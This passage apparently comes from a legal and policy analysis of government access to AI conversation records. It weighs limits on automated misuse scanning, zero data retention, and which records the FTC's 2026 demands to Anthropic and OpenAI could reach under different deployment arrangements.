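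To meet these concerns, de Mello Barreto suggests that a law could:

- limit automatic scanning to predefined signs of catastrophic misuse;
- prohibit the bulk transfer of conversations that the software has not flagged;
- require deletion after a fixed period, unless a warrant preserves the record;
- bar the police from using the data for other purposes;
- set up independent oversight boards, and let people sue over improper access.

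These would be useful limits on function creep, and the first would also narrow the constitutional risk. But a fixed list would miss new kinds of misuse. People may strongly resist a broader search, as the opposition to scanning private messages in the EU shows.

A law could require the deployer to keep records, wherever the model runs, without sending anything to the developer. Investigators could then request those records later. But this duty would remove some of the privacy that zero data retention (ZDR) provides, since a law firm that now keeps no conversations would have to start keeping them. The duty also would not guarantee that the log was complete.

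### Whom a subpoena reaches

On 14 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that an agency can issue before it sues. Each was more than 50 pages long and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency planned to send demands to other AI organisations later. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency had opened the investigation that summer.

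On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so it has a reason to compare a company's privacy promises with its conduct.

Such a demand covers documents that the recipient possesses or controls. The reports do not suggest that the FTC asked for business customers' conversations. If it did, the answer would depend on where those conversations were:

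| Arrangement | What the provider or developer could produce | What the FTC would have to seek elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with retention | Stored prompts and outputs, detector results, account details | The customer's own copies, if it wanted them |
| ZDR without customer-held logs | Detector results, account details, any content kept under an exception | Any copies the customer chose to make |
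| Private Safety Processing, customer's storage | Category and severity of alerts, account details | The conversations and full alerts, from the customer |
| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's storage | The same, plus encrypted conversations | The keys or a readable copy, from the customer |
| Air-gapped model | The contract and sales records | Everything about its use, from the customer |
| Open weights | Nothing about a particular user | Any records, from whoever ran the model |

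Executives can testify about how a detector works and which incidents they know of, but not about conversations they were never able to read.

The meaning of "control" is open to argument. Courts may require a company to produce documents that it has a legal right to obtain, even if somebody else stores them. A provider whose software has standing permission to read a customer's storage might seem to have such a right. The provider could argue that the permission covers only automatic safety checks. A customer that wants this argument to succeed should have the contract state that limit.

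Even when the provider has no text, an investigator can use its records to work out which customer to ask. The investigator might obtain the alert categories from OpenAI, notice a long series of severe ones from a single account, and then send that customer a demand for the conversations. This takes longer than getting everything from one company, and it warns the customer. An honest customer would preserve the logs and call its lawyers. Destroying logs to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, but a customer that let them expire after a few days, before anyone had asked for them, might not have broken any law.
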